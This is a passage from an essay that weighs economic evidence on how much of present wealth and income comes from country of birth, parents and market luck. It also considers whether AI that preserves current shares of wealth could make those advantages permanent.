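Migrants may be abler or more determined than people of the same age and schooling who stay behind. If so, those traits explain part of the ratio, and place explains less of it. Clemens and colleagues could not measure the traits, so they used a method developed by the economist Emily Oster to estimate how much they might matter.

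1. Calculate the wage gap between migrants and non-migrants with no adjustments. Call its logarithm a.
2. Calculate it again after accounting for schooling, age and sex. Call the new logarithm b. If b is smaller than a, migrants had advantages that the data can measure.
3. Assume that the unmeasured traits are as closely tied to migration as the measured ones, and that adding them would raise R-squared by a further 30%.
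4. Reduce b in proportion.

If Q and R are the values of R-squared before and after the measured traits enter the equation, the corrected figure is

b − (a − b) × (1.3R − R) / (R − Q).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 2.1, b is 2.0, Q is 0.30 and R is 0.40. The correction is 0.1 × 0.12 / 0.10 = 0.12, which lowers the logarithm from 2.0 to 1.88 and the wage ratio from 7.4 to about 6.6. The idea is that if measured advantages explain much of the difference in wages but change the migrants' premium only slightly, unmeasured ones are unlikely to change it much either.

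The correction makes a large difference for some countries. The ratio falls from 14.2 to 4.9 for Haiti and from 7.9 to 5.9 for India. It rises slightly for Yemen, to 16.4, because Yemeni migrants seem to have had lower earning potential than those who stayed. Morocco has the lowest corrected ratio, 1.7. The median is 3.95, and the average weighted by working-age population is 5.65, or a gain of about $13,700 a year. The published version, *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2019), reports about the same average gain.

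The ratios that Clemens and colleagues call lower bounds are lower bounds only if the third step is right. If unmeasured traits would double R-squared instead of raising it by 30%, the gain disappears for Haiti and Guyana but remains for the other 40 countries. *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008), an early version of the study, gave 2.7 for Bolivia and 8.4 for Nigeria, much lower than the 4.9 and 15.8 that the later method gives. The early figures also subtract the extra pay that people want for living far from home, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, it would be unwise to treat any one number as exact.

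Studies of migrants give some reason to trust the larger figures. Clemens and colleagues collected 11 estimates of how far unmeasured advantages inflate the apparent gain from migrating. The largest was 36%, and for some groups, such as Mexicans in the United States, the bias understated the gain. A bias of 36% could make a true ratio of 4 look like 5.4, but it could not produce a ratio of 4 if migrating brought no real gain.

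A comparison with Puerto Rico and Guam suggests that migration restrictions keep the premium high. People from these islands are American citizens and may work anywhere in the United States, and their wage ratios are only about 1.3 to 1.5. These are several times lower than the ratios for Haiti and the Philippines, which are comparably distant from the mainland. Clemens and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive because Puerto Rico receives large federal payments and Guam has American military bases. But the ratio between West and East Germany also fell to about 1.3 within years of the border opening. These comparisons support Tan's claim that a birthplace becomes a serious disadvantage largely because of rules about who may cross which border.

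The place premium probably understates the full effect of being born in a poor country, because it compares men with the same schooling, and a boy born in Haiti is less likely to get that schooling. But the premium is also what one more migrant would gain at present wages, and those wages would change if hundreds of millions of people moved.

### Visa lotteries

Visa lotteries deal with self-selection more directly. Everyone who enters wants to emigrate, and the winners are chosen at random, so winners and losers should be similar on average in ambition and ability as well as schooling.

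New Zealand has run such a lottery for Tonga since 2002, with room for 250 people a year, including the winners' spouses and children. In *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues followed people who entered between 2002 and 2005. Of 4,696 applicants, 367 won, and 307 of the winners moved. In the first year, moving raised a migrant's income 263% above what it would have been in Tonga.

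That gain is very large, but it is only about half of the gap between average incomes in the two countries, so comparing Tongans with New Zealanders would have exaggerated what a Tongan could gain by moving. The lottery also confirmed that migrants are a select group, since comparing them with Tongans who had not applied overstated the gain by about a third.

Gibson and colleagues surveyed the same groups again almost ten years later. The migrants earned almost 300% more than people who had stayed in Tonga. This gap had changed little since the first survey, even though the migrants had had time to learn how things work in New Zealand and had given up careers at home. Nearly the whole benefit had therefore come at once, as one would expect if the advantage lies mostly in the place. However, many of the migrants already spoke English and had relatives in New Zealand, so they had less to learn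 than most migrants. The survey detected no gain for relatives in Tonga outside the migrant's immediate family.

A lottery for American work visas provides evidence about skilled workers like Tunde. *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps* (Clemens 2010) studied Indian programmers who belonged to the same work teams, used the same technology and produced software that is easy to sell anywhere. Chance determined which of them got to the United States. Working outside India raised the same person's wage about sixfold, the same ratio as in the invented example of Claire and Tunde. Clemens estimated that country of work alone accounts for about three-quarters of the productivity gap between India and the richest countries in this industry. A later version, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens 2013), concludes more cautiously that skill, technology and the ease of trading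 the product together explain much less than half of the earnings gap, and that location may explain much of the rest.

How much migrants gain depends on the route. A review of this research by Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, reports that migrating to Malaysia through a job lottery tripled Bangladeshis' incomes. In an experiment with Indian construction workers, moving to the United Arab Emirates doubled incomes, but the expense, strain and separation offset a substantial part of the gain. Yang and colleagues note that hardly any other research has weighed the drawbacks of migrating against the benefits.

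*Global Value of Cities* compares the same workers' pay before and after they change cities. It attributes 93% of the wage change in moves between countries to the cities themselves, and 45% to 73% in moves within a country. People choose when and where to move, so this is weaker evidence than a lottery, but it covers many more places.

Together, these studies make it very likely that the country people live in causes much of the citizenship premium. Moving from a poor country to a rich one multiplies an ordinary worker's real income by something like two to six, and by more for a few countries. The 93-fold gap is much larger because it compares whole populations in the richest and poorest places, which also differ in schooling and health.

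### Whether the gaps are closing

Milanovic's data are from 2008, and the gaps between countries have changed since. He measured the earlier trend by splitting world inequality into a part between countries and a part within them. His index, the mean log deviation, takes the logarithm of average world income divided by each person's income and averages the result over everyone. The part between countries is the value the index would have if everyone earned their country's average income.

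In a hypothetical world of four people, two live in a poor country and have incomes of 10 and 30, and two live in a rich country and have incomes of 60 and 100. The world average is 50, and the index is 0.31. If each person had their country's average income, 20 or 80, the index would be 0.22. So differences between the countries account for about 72% of this world's inequality.

Milanovic put the share of global income inequality that lies between countries at 81% in 1988 and 70% in 2008. Some of this fall may be because the 1988 data cover fewer countries. In the more comparable surveys from 1993 to 2008, the share fell from 76% to 70%, mainly because of fast growth in China and India.

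The share of inequality that lies between countries can also fall because inequality within countries has grown. Over the two decades, the index for gaps between countries fell from 86 to 68, and the part within countries rose from about 21 to 31. Using the Gini coefficient, Milanovic found that inequality between countries fell by only about 4%.

The decline appears to have continued. The World Inequality Lab's 2022 report put the between-country share at 57% in 1980 and 32% in 2020. These levels are not comparable with Milanovic's, because the Lab uses a different index and counts high incomes that household surveys tend to miss, but both show a decline. The recent narrowing of the gap in spending that Brookings found is also consistent with poorer countries gaining, though it includes changes within countries. A premium calculated from 2008 surveys is therefore probably too high for many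 Asian countries in 2026.

The citizenship premium is probably still large, since the World Inequality Lab's figures put average wealth in Sub-Saharan Africa at less than a sixteenth of that in North America and Oceania. A country with a twentieth of American income per head would need about a century to catch up if its income grew 3% a year relative to America's. Milanovic expected in 2015 that even a hundred years of much faster growth in poor countries would not eliminate the premium, and AI could prevent such growth from continuing.

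### From wages to capital

Nearly all of this evidence is about income, and the best of it is about wages. If AI did nearly all the work, the place premium would disappear along with wages.

That would not make people in different countries equal, because they would still have different amounts of capital. A country's *national capital* is everything that its residents, companies and government own, minus what they owe to foreigners. The following example uses invented figures for two countries. Their national capital per person differs by a factor of 16, similar to the gap in wealth between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa, and capital earns 5% a year in both.

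| Yearly income per person | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | $40,000 | $3,750 | 10.7 |
| Average income from capital | $20,000 | $1,250 | 16 |
| Average total now | $60,000 | $5,000 | 12 |
| Average total without wages | $20,000 | $1,250 | 16 |
| Person with no property, without wages | $0 | $0 | none |
| The same person, if the state taxes income from capital at 30% and pays it out equally | $6,000 | $375 | 16 |

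If the populations are equal, people in the rich country have 92% of the two countries' income now and would have 94% without wages. AI would probably raise the return on capital a great deal, but this would not change the ratios as long as the return rose equally in both countries. So the average premium would remain after wages ended, and in this example it would grow.

Who receives the citizenship premium would change if people no longer earned wages. Today an American with no savings benefits from being in the United States because employers there pay well. Without wages, he would have as small a share of future wealth as a Nigerian with no savings, unless his government gave him part of the country's capital or the income from it. If it did, his citizenship would be worth a great deal because it would be his only source of income. A poor country's government taxing at the same rate would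 have only a sixteenth as much to give each person.

This payment may bring less influence than the ratio of 16 suggests, because someone with $6,000 a year would spend nearly all of it on necessities. The premium in influence would therefore go mainly to people in rich countries who own a lot, and to the governments that tax them.

Past wages matter even if future ones do not, because people have saved some of them. A migrant who gains $13,700 a year and saves a tenth of the gain has about $41,000 after thirty years, before interest. Someone who stayed at home never had that money to save. People have been saving part of the place premium as capital for decades, and AI that preserves present shares would preserve the resulting advantage long after the wages had stopped.

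Present wealth is an uncertain guide to how capital will be divided after AI. Shares in AI companies, computer chips and sources of energy could become far more valuable than houses or ordinary factories. Since investors in a few rich countries own most of the leading AI companies, the gap could grow much wider than sixteen to one. Some poor countries have minerals, land or sunlight that an AI economy would need, which could narrow the gap. But a mine in Congo adds little to Congolese capital if a foreign company owns it and the state collects little tax.

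Citizenship also brings political influence, which figures for capital leave out. An American with no property can vote for the government that makes the laws for American AI companies. However good an engineer Tunde is, he can vote only for a Nigerian government, which has much less power over those companies. Nobody has measured this part of the premium, and it could matter more than the income if governments decide what AI systems may do and whose property they protect.

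## How much present wealth comes from parents and market luck

Country of birth can't explain why one American owns a thousand times as much as another, so within a country the objection to preserving present shares of influence relies on parents and market luck. Economists have measured the influence of parents in some detail, but they know much less about luck because nobody can observe how large a fortune would have been if events had gone differently.

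### Income from one generation to the next

*Persistence* is the fraction of a relative advantage that passes from one generation to the next. For income, economists usually measure it with the *intergenerational elasticity*, which is the number β in

ln(child's income) = α + β ln(parent's income) + u.

Here α is a constant, u stands for everything unrelated to the parent's income, and both incomes should be typical of a whole working life. If β is 0, the parent's income does not predict the child's. If β is 0.5, a man whose father earned four times as much as his neighbour's father can expect to earn about twice as much as his neighbour, since 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

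*Social Mobility in Western Countries* (Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes, 2026) lists comparable estimates for 29 rich countries from the World Bank's *Global Database on Intergenerational Mobility*, which covers only fathers and sons. The sons were between 30 and 55 in about 2015. The compilers predicted the fathers' earnings from education, experience and occupation because they did not observe those earnings directly.

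| Country | Elasticity | Expected ratio of sons' earnings if one father earned four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Sweden | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| France | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| United States | 0.54 | 2.1 |

Nybom and colleagues warn that the figure for any single country can be noisy. For the United States, estimates vary by method about as much as they differ between Denmark and France. Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures*, applied several methods to one long-running US survey. Averaging three years of mid-life income for each generation gave an elasticity of 0.43. The method from *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility* (2025), which allows for the faster income growth of children from affluent families, gave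 0.50. His own method, which uses machine learning to reconstruct years missing from the survey, gave 0.64.

The low figure is probably too low, because income measured over a few years can hide much of the advantage. A young lawyer, for example, may earn little more than an electrician of the same age but three times as much at 50. It is less clear how to treat parents' unusually good and bad years. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) points out that if these swings are errors in the data, the ordinary estimate makes society look more mobile than it is. If they are real market luck, the ordinary estimate describes the persistence of income correctly.

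If incomes are equally spread in both generations, the fraction of the variation in log income that parents' income accounts for is the square of the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of a person's income comes from his parents. The fraction is 18% for an elasticity of 0.43 and 41% for 0.64, so the same survey supports both figures.

Parents' income is only one of the circumstances people can't control. *Global estimates of opportunity and mobility* (2026) uses household surveys from 72 countries to estimate how much of each country's income inequality reflects unequal opportunities. The average is 40.9%, and the same database gives 41.6% for the United States.

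### How much wealth people inherit

The economist Franco Modigliani estimated that 20% to 30% of American wealth was inherited, while Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers put the share at 80%. Garbinti (2018), in *The share of inheritance in aggregate wealth*, explains that they used the same data but disagreed about the returns that heirs earn on bequests.

Suppose three people own 800 units of wealth between them. Two of them inherited something long ago, and any sum left untouched since then would have tripled.

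| Person | Inherited | Inheritance plus all returns | Owns now | Inherited part, third method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heir who lives off her money | 100 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Saver with a small inheritance | 50 | 150 | 400 | 150 |
| Saver with no inheritance | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 450 | 800 | 300 |

Modigliani adjusted bequests only for inflation, which would make the inherited share here 150 out of 800, or 19%. This treats the heir as having saved 50 units herself, although she only left some of her returns unspent. Kotlikoff and Summers added all the returns, which gives 56%, but that counts 300 units for the heir, who owns only 150 because she spent the rest.

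The last column uses a method by Thomas Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, which the economist Gabriel Zucman calls the correct measure in his lecture notes. A person is classed as an heir if she owns less than her inheritance would now be worth with its returns, and all her wealth counts as inherited. For everyone else, only the inheritance and its returns count as inherited. The inherited share of wealth is 38% by this method, and it cannot exceed 100%.

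This is the most sensible of the three methods, but it involves a moral judgment as well as an accounting one. The saver with the small inheritance could have spent it but left it invested. Someone who admires thrift may want to credit him with part of the returns, though a person who inherited nothing had no chance to show the same restraint.

Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty use this method in *On the share of inheritance in aggregate wealth* to estimate that inheritance made up 70% to 80% of European wealth in the years before 1910. The share fell to 30% or 40% between 1950 and 1980, after two wars and a depression destroyed many old fortunes, and rose again to 50% to 60% by about 2010. The American trend is less certain. Garbinti puts the American share at about 50% when Europe's was lowest, while Van Langenhove (2026), in *Who Reaches the Top?*, cites studies that put it at 35% to 45%.

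The inherited share of national wealth does not measure how far inheritance explains who is rich. Van Langenhove followed Americans in the survey Puerta-Cuartas used. By their early sixties, 70% of the wealthiest tenth had received a gift or inheritance, compared with 24% of the poorest tenth, and the wealthy had received more. Yet subtracting these transfers from everyone's wealth would barely change inequality and, if anything, would increase it very slightly.

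This is possible because a smaller bequest can increase a poorer person's wealth by a larger proportion. Suppose one woman owns $1 million and inherits $200,000, while another owns $50,000 and inherits $40,000. The first inherits five times as much, but the ratio of their wealth falls from 20 to about 13. Timing also matters, because the typical recipient was about 50 when the transfer arrived, and most recipients who reached the top tenth were already wealthy by then.

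So late bequests probably didn't make most of these people rich. Van Langenhove suspects that family background and earlier help contributed more, such as a parent paying for university or a house deposit. Surveys mostly miss such help. His data include only about half of the flow of gifts and bequests that Alvaredo and colleagues estimate, and cover the richest 1% poorly, so they are weak evidence about the large dynastic fortunes that would matter most for shares of influence.

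### Upbringing, gifts and genes

Children of rich parents might become rich because they inherit useful abilities, grow up in a rich home, or receive money from their parents. Adoption studies help separate the effect of genes from the effects of upbringing and money.

Between 1965 and 1986, many Norwegian couples adopted infants from South Korea. The couples could not choose a child's sex or background, and the Korean agency matched infants to approved families in the order their applications arrived, so the matching was close to random. Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, followed 2,254 of these children until they were about 36 on average. Adoptees whose adoptive parents had $10,000 more wealth had, on average, $2,250 more as adults. For Norwegians who grew up with their biological parents, the difference was $5,750.

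Upbringing and gifts account for an estimated 39% of the link between parents' and children's wealth when wealth is compared in dollars. Comparing people's ranks in the wealth distribution gives a link of 0.16 for adoptees and 0.24 for other children, which implies a share of about 65%. In families with both kinds of children, the dollar figures imply 59%, though that sample is small. The dollar comparison gives more weight to very large fortunes, and neither comparison is obviously correct.

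Fagereng and colleagues also studied how rich adoptive parents made their children richer. Children's education, income, financial training and recorded gifts and bequests from parents together explained about 37% of the effect. The gifts and bequests accounted for nearly all of that, or about $740 of the $2,250. The rest of the effect may come from unrecorded help or from habits of saving and investing. For example, adoptees were more likely to own shares if their adoptive parents did.

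*Poor Little Rich Kids?* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2019) uses data on the biological and adoptive parents of 2,598 Swedes. A rise of 10 percentiles in the adoptive parents' wealth went with a rise of 2.7 percentiles in the child's, compared with 1.1 for the biological parents. This was before the children had inherited anything. When Black and colleagues left out parents with extreme wealth and added families in which both adoptive parents had died, the adoptive figure rose from 2.3 to 5.1. That increase rests on little more than a hundred additional families. Caseworkers did not match children with adoptive parents at random, although checks suggest that this caused little bias.

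Biological parents mattered more than adoptive ones for education. Wealth seems to be different because parents can give it to a child who has no talent for making it. This difference is strong evidence against the idea that rich families stay rich mainly because their children are more able.

People choose neither their genes nor their upbringing, and Rawls would call both arbitrary, so separating their effects does not show which part of the advantage is undeserved. The distinction matters more to someone who thinks, like Nozick, that people are entitled to whatever their own talents bring. Such a person could accept the advantage that comes through genes but would need a separate defence of gifts from parents.

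### The freedom to give

The best defence of gifts is based on the giver's freedom to use her own money. If a woman who has earned a million dollars is allowed to spend it all on a yacht, it seems strange to stop her from giving it to her daughter, even though the daughter has done nothing to deserve it.

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift examine how far this freedom extends in *Family Values* (2014). Their argument has roughly these steps.

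1. Close relationships with parents are enormously valuable to children, and to the parents as well.
2. Parents may therefore do the things that such relationships need, even if these give their children an advantage over others.
3. Leaving a child a fortune, or buying an elite education, is not something that a close relationship needs.
4. So the value of the family does not give parents a right to pass on advantages in these ways.

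Brighouse and Swift's best-known example of what parents may do for their children is reading bedtime stories. Reading to a child helps her at school, and some children have nobody to read to them. But unlike an inheritance tax, a ban on bedtime stories would destroy something much more important than equal opportunity.

The third step is the weakest. A farm the family has worked for generations, or the house where the children grew up, can be part of what parents and children share. But few relationships would suffer if a daughter inherited $2 million instead of $200 million. Hayek, the economist and defender of free markets, made a more practical objection in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that parents who could not leave money would favour their children in other ways, such as placing them in well-paid positions, and that this would be more wasteful and more unjust. He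 may be right about a complete ban, but a moderate tax gives parents less reason to look for substitutes than a ban would.

Even Nozick came to favour limits on inheritance. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he proposed that people should be able to leave what they had earned but not what they had inherited, so a fortune could pass down only once.

The freedom to give explains how a child can have a claim to something she doesn't deserve, but it is a weaker defence of passing on a fixed share of influence. In a world a thousand times richer, a parent can keep her child safe and comfortable without passing on the same share of its wealth. If she also wants her child to have more say than other people's children, the gift comes at their expense, and her generosity doesn't determine whether they should accept it.

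### Hayek on value and merit

Hayek largely rejected the common defense of market incomes that successful people earned them. He thought merit depends on how hard someone tried and what they could have known, while markets pay for the value of the result to others. Two chemists who work equally hard for ten years on equally promising drugs have equal merit, but if only one drug works, patients have no reason to buy the other.

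Hayek saw no good way to pay people according to merit. Somebody would have to judge everyone's efforts and motives, and people would lose the information they get from prices about which work others want done. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he compared the market to a game of both skill and chance. He also admitted to a dilemma about whether to teach the young that effort brings success. The belief makes people try harder, but some who deserve to succeed will fail, and some who don't will succeed.

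So one of the market's strongest supporters accepts much of the objection's second premise, that advantages from market luck are undeserved. He rejects the usual conclusion because he defends market incomes on the grounds that they benefit everyone. That defence covers large rewards for useful work, but it is less convincing for rewards that last forever, since people would still start companies even if their descendants could not expect a fixed fraction of the universe.

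### Hit songs and winning stocks

Luck's role in market success is hard to measure because history happens only once. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them young, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

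Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads gave a measure of each song's quality that did not depend on what other people liked. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors there had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and the site assigned visitors at random, so differences between the worlds' charts came from chance.

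Popularity was more unequal and harder to predict when people could see what others had chosen. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the page. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality, but Watts later reported that it came first in one world and 40th in another. He also reported that a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for popularity.

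Downloads of free songs are limited evidence about fortunes, since buyers of trucks or microchips probably look more closely at what they are getting. Salganik and Watts also found limits to luck in a later experiment, where they reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. Most songs kept their false rank, but the very best ones recovered over time. Even so, early history may matter a great deal for the many fortunes that come from products people use because others do, such as social networks and operating systems.

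Stock returns are just as unequal. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder calculated how much about 25,000 companies traded in the United States between 1926 and 2016 had earned their shareholders beyond the return on short-term government debt. The total was nearly $35 trillion. About 90 companies account for half of it, and the best 4% account for all of it because the gains and losses of the others cancelled out.

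This doesn't prove that the winners were lucky, since they may have been more skilled, but chance alone can produce similar results. Suppose 1,024 equally skilled investors each start with $100,000 and toss a coin every year, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. If the results match the odds exactly, after ten years average wealth is $163,000, median wealth is $59,000, and the one investor who threw ten heads has nearly $5.8 million. The luckiest 56, about 5% of the group, own 42% of the money.

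Most shareholders can avoid this sort of luck by buying a little of every company, so a person who puts all his savings into one stock is mostly responsible for the result, which in Dworkin's terms is option luck. Founders and early employees, who hold many of the largest fortunes, usually can't spread their risks this way.

### Evidence for skill

Using twelve years of Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues found large differences in investment returns that persisted from year to year, which would not happen if returns were all luck (*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, 2020). People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points more a year on their net worth than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax.

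Some of this persistence comes from people's willingness to take risks and from investments open only to the wealthy. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues think that financial knowledge and talent for business also contribute. But returns are also correlated between parents and children, so part of what looks like skill may be another family advantage.

The most direct evidence for skill concerns private businesses. Many of the highest American incomes are profits from firms such as medical practices, car dealerships and law firms, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, linked 11 million firms to their owners and found that profits fell by about three-quarters when an owner retired or died young. Profits would have fallen much less if they had come mainly from the firms' buildings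 and equipment.

Smith and his co-authors conclude that the typical top earner gets most of her income from her own *human capital*, meaning everything valuable about an owner that she can't sell or hand over. This is good evidence against the idea that the rich are idle heirs, but weaker evidence that they deserve their incomes, because human capital includes inborn talent, an expensive education and a father's friends as well as effort. The study also concerns income more than accumulated wealth, and provides less evidence about billionaires, whose fortunes consist largely of shares in big companies that can outlast them.

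### Shares in AI companies

Anthropic announced that investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. A stake held throughout those eleven months became about five times as valuable, after adjusting for the new shares the company sold in the last two rounds. OpenAI's value rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, when, as CNBC reported, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares. That month, the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

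Chance only partly explains who owns these shares. Some early employees turned down safer jobs, and their work helped the companies succeed. Nvidia spent years on software that let researchers use its graphics chips for general computing, long before this became profitable. But many of its early shareholders were betting on video games, and they made the same profit per share as anyone who foresaw the AI boom.

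Timing also affects wealth for reasons that have little to do with merit. If two equally good engineers joined Anthropic eleven months apart and each received shares worth the same amount when they joined, the earlier one's shares would have been worth about five times as much as the later one's by February 2026. Some of that difference might be fair pay for the extra risk and the extra months of work. A third engineer might have worked just as hard at a rival that failed, leaving their shares worthless.

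The same figures show how much a preserved share could depend on the baseline date. Between March 2025 and February 2026, an early employee who neither bought nor sold anything would have seen her fraction of the world's wealth, and with it her claim to influence, grow about fivefold. This growth would have come from a change in investors' expectations about the future, and those expectations could change again.

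### Why no single percentage will do

Milanovic said in an interview with Demos, an American think tank, that country and parents explain around two-thirds of a person's income, and that adding sex, race and other unearned factors would probably take this above 80%.

That could be about right as a description of inequality. But studies like Milanovic's explain a share of the variation between people's incomes, not a share of any one person's income. Someone with exactly the average income adds nothing to that variation, though her income may still depend on her parents and country. Milanovic also counts luck, along with effort and work, as a source of "good inequality". Someone who considers market luck undeserved would need a higher figure, and someone who thinks people deserve what they earn from their inborn talents would need a lower one.

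A deeper problem is that the effects of the causes of a fortune multiply. Suppose a founder would have had $1 million with ordinary parents, luck and skill. Her parents' help multiplied that by five, market luck by ten and skill by two, so she has $100 million.

| Cause | Her fortune without it | Part that depends on it | Share if we compare logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' help | $20 million | 80% | 35% |
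| Market luck | $10 million | 90% | 50% |
| Skill | $50 million | 50% | 15% |

The parts in the third column add up to 220%, because removing any one cause would remove most of the money. Using logarithms makes the shares add up to 100%, but only by counting every doubling of wealth as equally important. If we add the causes one at a time, the shares depend on the order, since skill adds $1 million to her fortune if it comes first and $50 million if it comes last. So skill is responsible for 1%, 15% or 50% of the fortune, and we couldn't determine which figure is right from any further facts about her life.

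A bequest is wholly undeserved by the heir, whatever right the parent had to give it. Inherited wealth makes up somewhere between a third and three-fifths of all wealth in the rich countries economists have studied. Among people who tried equally hard at similar things, the very richest were almost certainly lucky as well, since many others with the same talent ended up with much less, so a modest fortune from a well-run medical practice is better evidence of skill than a billion dollars in shares.

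These claims are enough for the first premise of the objection, which requires only that present shares depend heavily on birth and luck. A government that wanted to let people keep exactly the wealth they deserve would need more, because it would have to choose a figure for each fortune. People who agreed on every fact about the founder could still disagree about whether she should keep $1 million or $50 million.

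## How an advantage of birth could become permanent

Advantages of birth and luck usually fade. A rich merchant's great-grandchildren may be better off than average, but they are rarely as far ahead as he was. The objection's fourth premise is that share-preserving AI would stop this, leaving families where they stood at the baseline.

### How quickly an advantage fades

The speed depends on persistence. Suppose one family has R times as much as another, and persistence is p. After n generations, the expected ratio between the families follows from

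ln(ratio) = pⁿ × ln(R).

If R is 8 and p is 0.6, then ln(8) is 2.08 and 0.6 to the power 5 is 0.078. Their product is 0.16, so after five generations the eightfold lead has shrunk to a ratio of e to the power 0.16, or about 1.18.

| Persistence | Lead after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.5 times | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.9 | 6.5 times | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
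| 1 | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 9.8 times | 28 times | 220 times |

For American incomes, persistence is probably about 0.5 or 0.6. The formula describes the average of many families and assumes that grandparents affect their grandchildren only through the parents. A trust that pays every generation directly would slow the decline.

An advantage lasts forever only if persistence is at least 1. Even at 0.99, the logarithm of the gap would halve every 69 generations, or about 2,000 years. But the formula measures time in generations rather than years. If medicine let people live for thousands of years, those who were rich at the baseline could stay rich without heirs.

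### When shares stay exactly the same

A household's wealth grows each year at the rate

g = s × (r(1 − t) + w/k),

where s is the fraction of its income that it saves, r is the return on its wealth, t is the tax rate on that return, w is its wage after tax and k is its wealth. If s, r and t are the same for everyone, only w/k can make one household's wealth grow faster than another's. Among people with equal wages, w/k is largest for those who own least, so wages help them catch up.

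Suppose one household owns $800,000 and another owns $100,000. Each earns $50,000 a year, gets a return of 5% and saves a fifth of its income, and there are no taxes.

| | Richer household | Poorer household | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth now | $800,000 | $100,000 | 8 |
| Wealth after 30 years, with wages | $1,426,000 | $483,000 | 3.0 |
| Wealth after 30 years, without wages | $1,078,000 | $135,000 | 8 |

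Without wages, both fortunes grow by 1% a year and the ratio between them never changes. A higher return would make both households richer without changing the ratio. A flat tax on returns wouldn't change it either, unless the government paid out the proceeds equally, because those payments would work like a wage.

Shares stay fixed when nobody earns wages and everyone has the same returns, saving rate and taxes. Equal saving is the hardest condition to meet. The poorer household's return is only $5,000 a year, so it would have to live on $4,000 to save a fifth. If it spent more than $5,000, its share would fall.

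### What breaks up fortunes today

In his 2014 essay on capital accumulation, Christiano began with a similar model, in which whoever controls resources now controls whatever those resources produce. A person with 1% of the world's resources who reinvested everything would then keep at least 1% indefinitely. He called the model naive and listed reasons it fails to describe the past. Most of the world's income goes to workers, so someone with 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of world income. Governments also tax large owners, and when owners die, the heirs or managers who take over have their own aims.

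Christiano thought machine intelligence could reverse each of these. If machines did the work, someone who owned 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of the income that would once have been paid as wages. An owner could leave his fortune to an AI that shared his aims exactly, and copies of that AI could manage it indefinitely. Machines might even gain the vote, and if they voted as their owners wished, politics would no longer reliably work against large owners. This is the most speculative point, since human voters would first have to agree to it.

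Other forces work against large fortunes as well.

| What reduces a lead | How it works today | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | People without property save from their pay | AI does the work |
| New firms | Founders with little money overtake established owners | AI starts the firms, and investors own the AI |
| Spending | Owners or heirs spend more than their returns | Trusts or AI managers reinvest the money |
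| Division among heirs | Each child receives only part of the fortune | Owners have few children or do not die |
| Taxes | Governments take from large owners and pay others | Owners move capital abroad or control the government |
| War | Fighting destroys property, and governments seize more | AI helps keep the peace |
| Death | Heirs and managers have other aims and less ability | Owners live longer or leave AI managers in charge |

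Dividing fortunes among heirs narrows the gap between rich and poor families only if the rich have more children than other people, or marry people poorer than themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that a fortune that passes to four children, each of whom has four more, ends up in sixteenths. But if poor families also have four children each, their property is divided just as quickly and the relative gap stays the same.

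Fortunes have also faded because it was hard to invest in the whole economy. In a June 2026 discussion, Patel asked why the Rockefellers' descendants do not own far more of the world. One answer he gave is that before index funds, a family had to pick the right companies for its wealth to keep up with the economy. Most of today's value comes from a small fraction of companies, and families that missed those fell behind. AI advisers could make that mistake much rarer.

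### Capital in place of labour

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) makes the best-known argument that inequality will grow in an automated economy. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can replace workers.

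They argue that he was wrong about the past because capital and labour need each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each addition earns less and labour becomes more valuable, so the process corrects itself.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In the standard model,

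(capital's income) / (labour's income) = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

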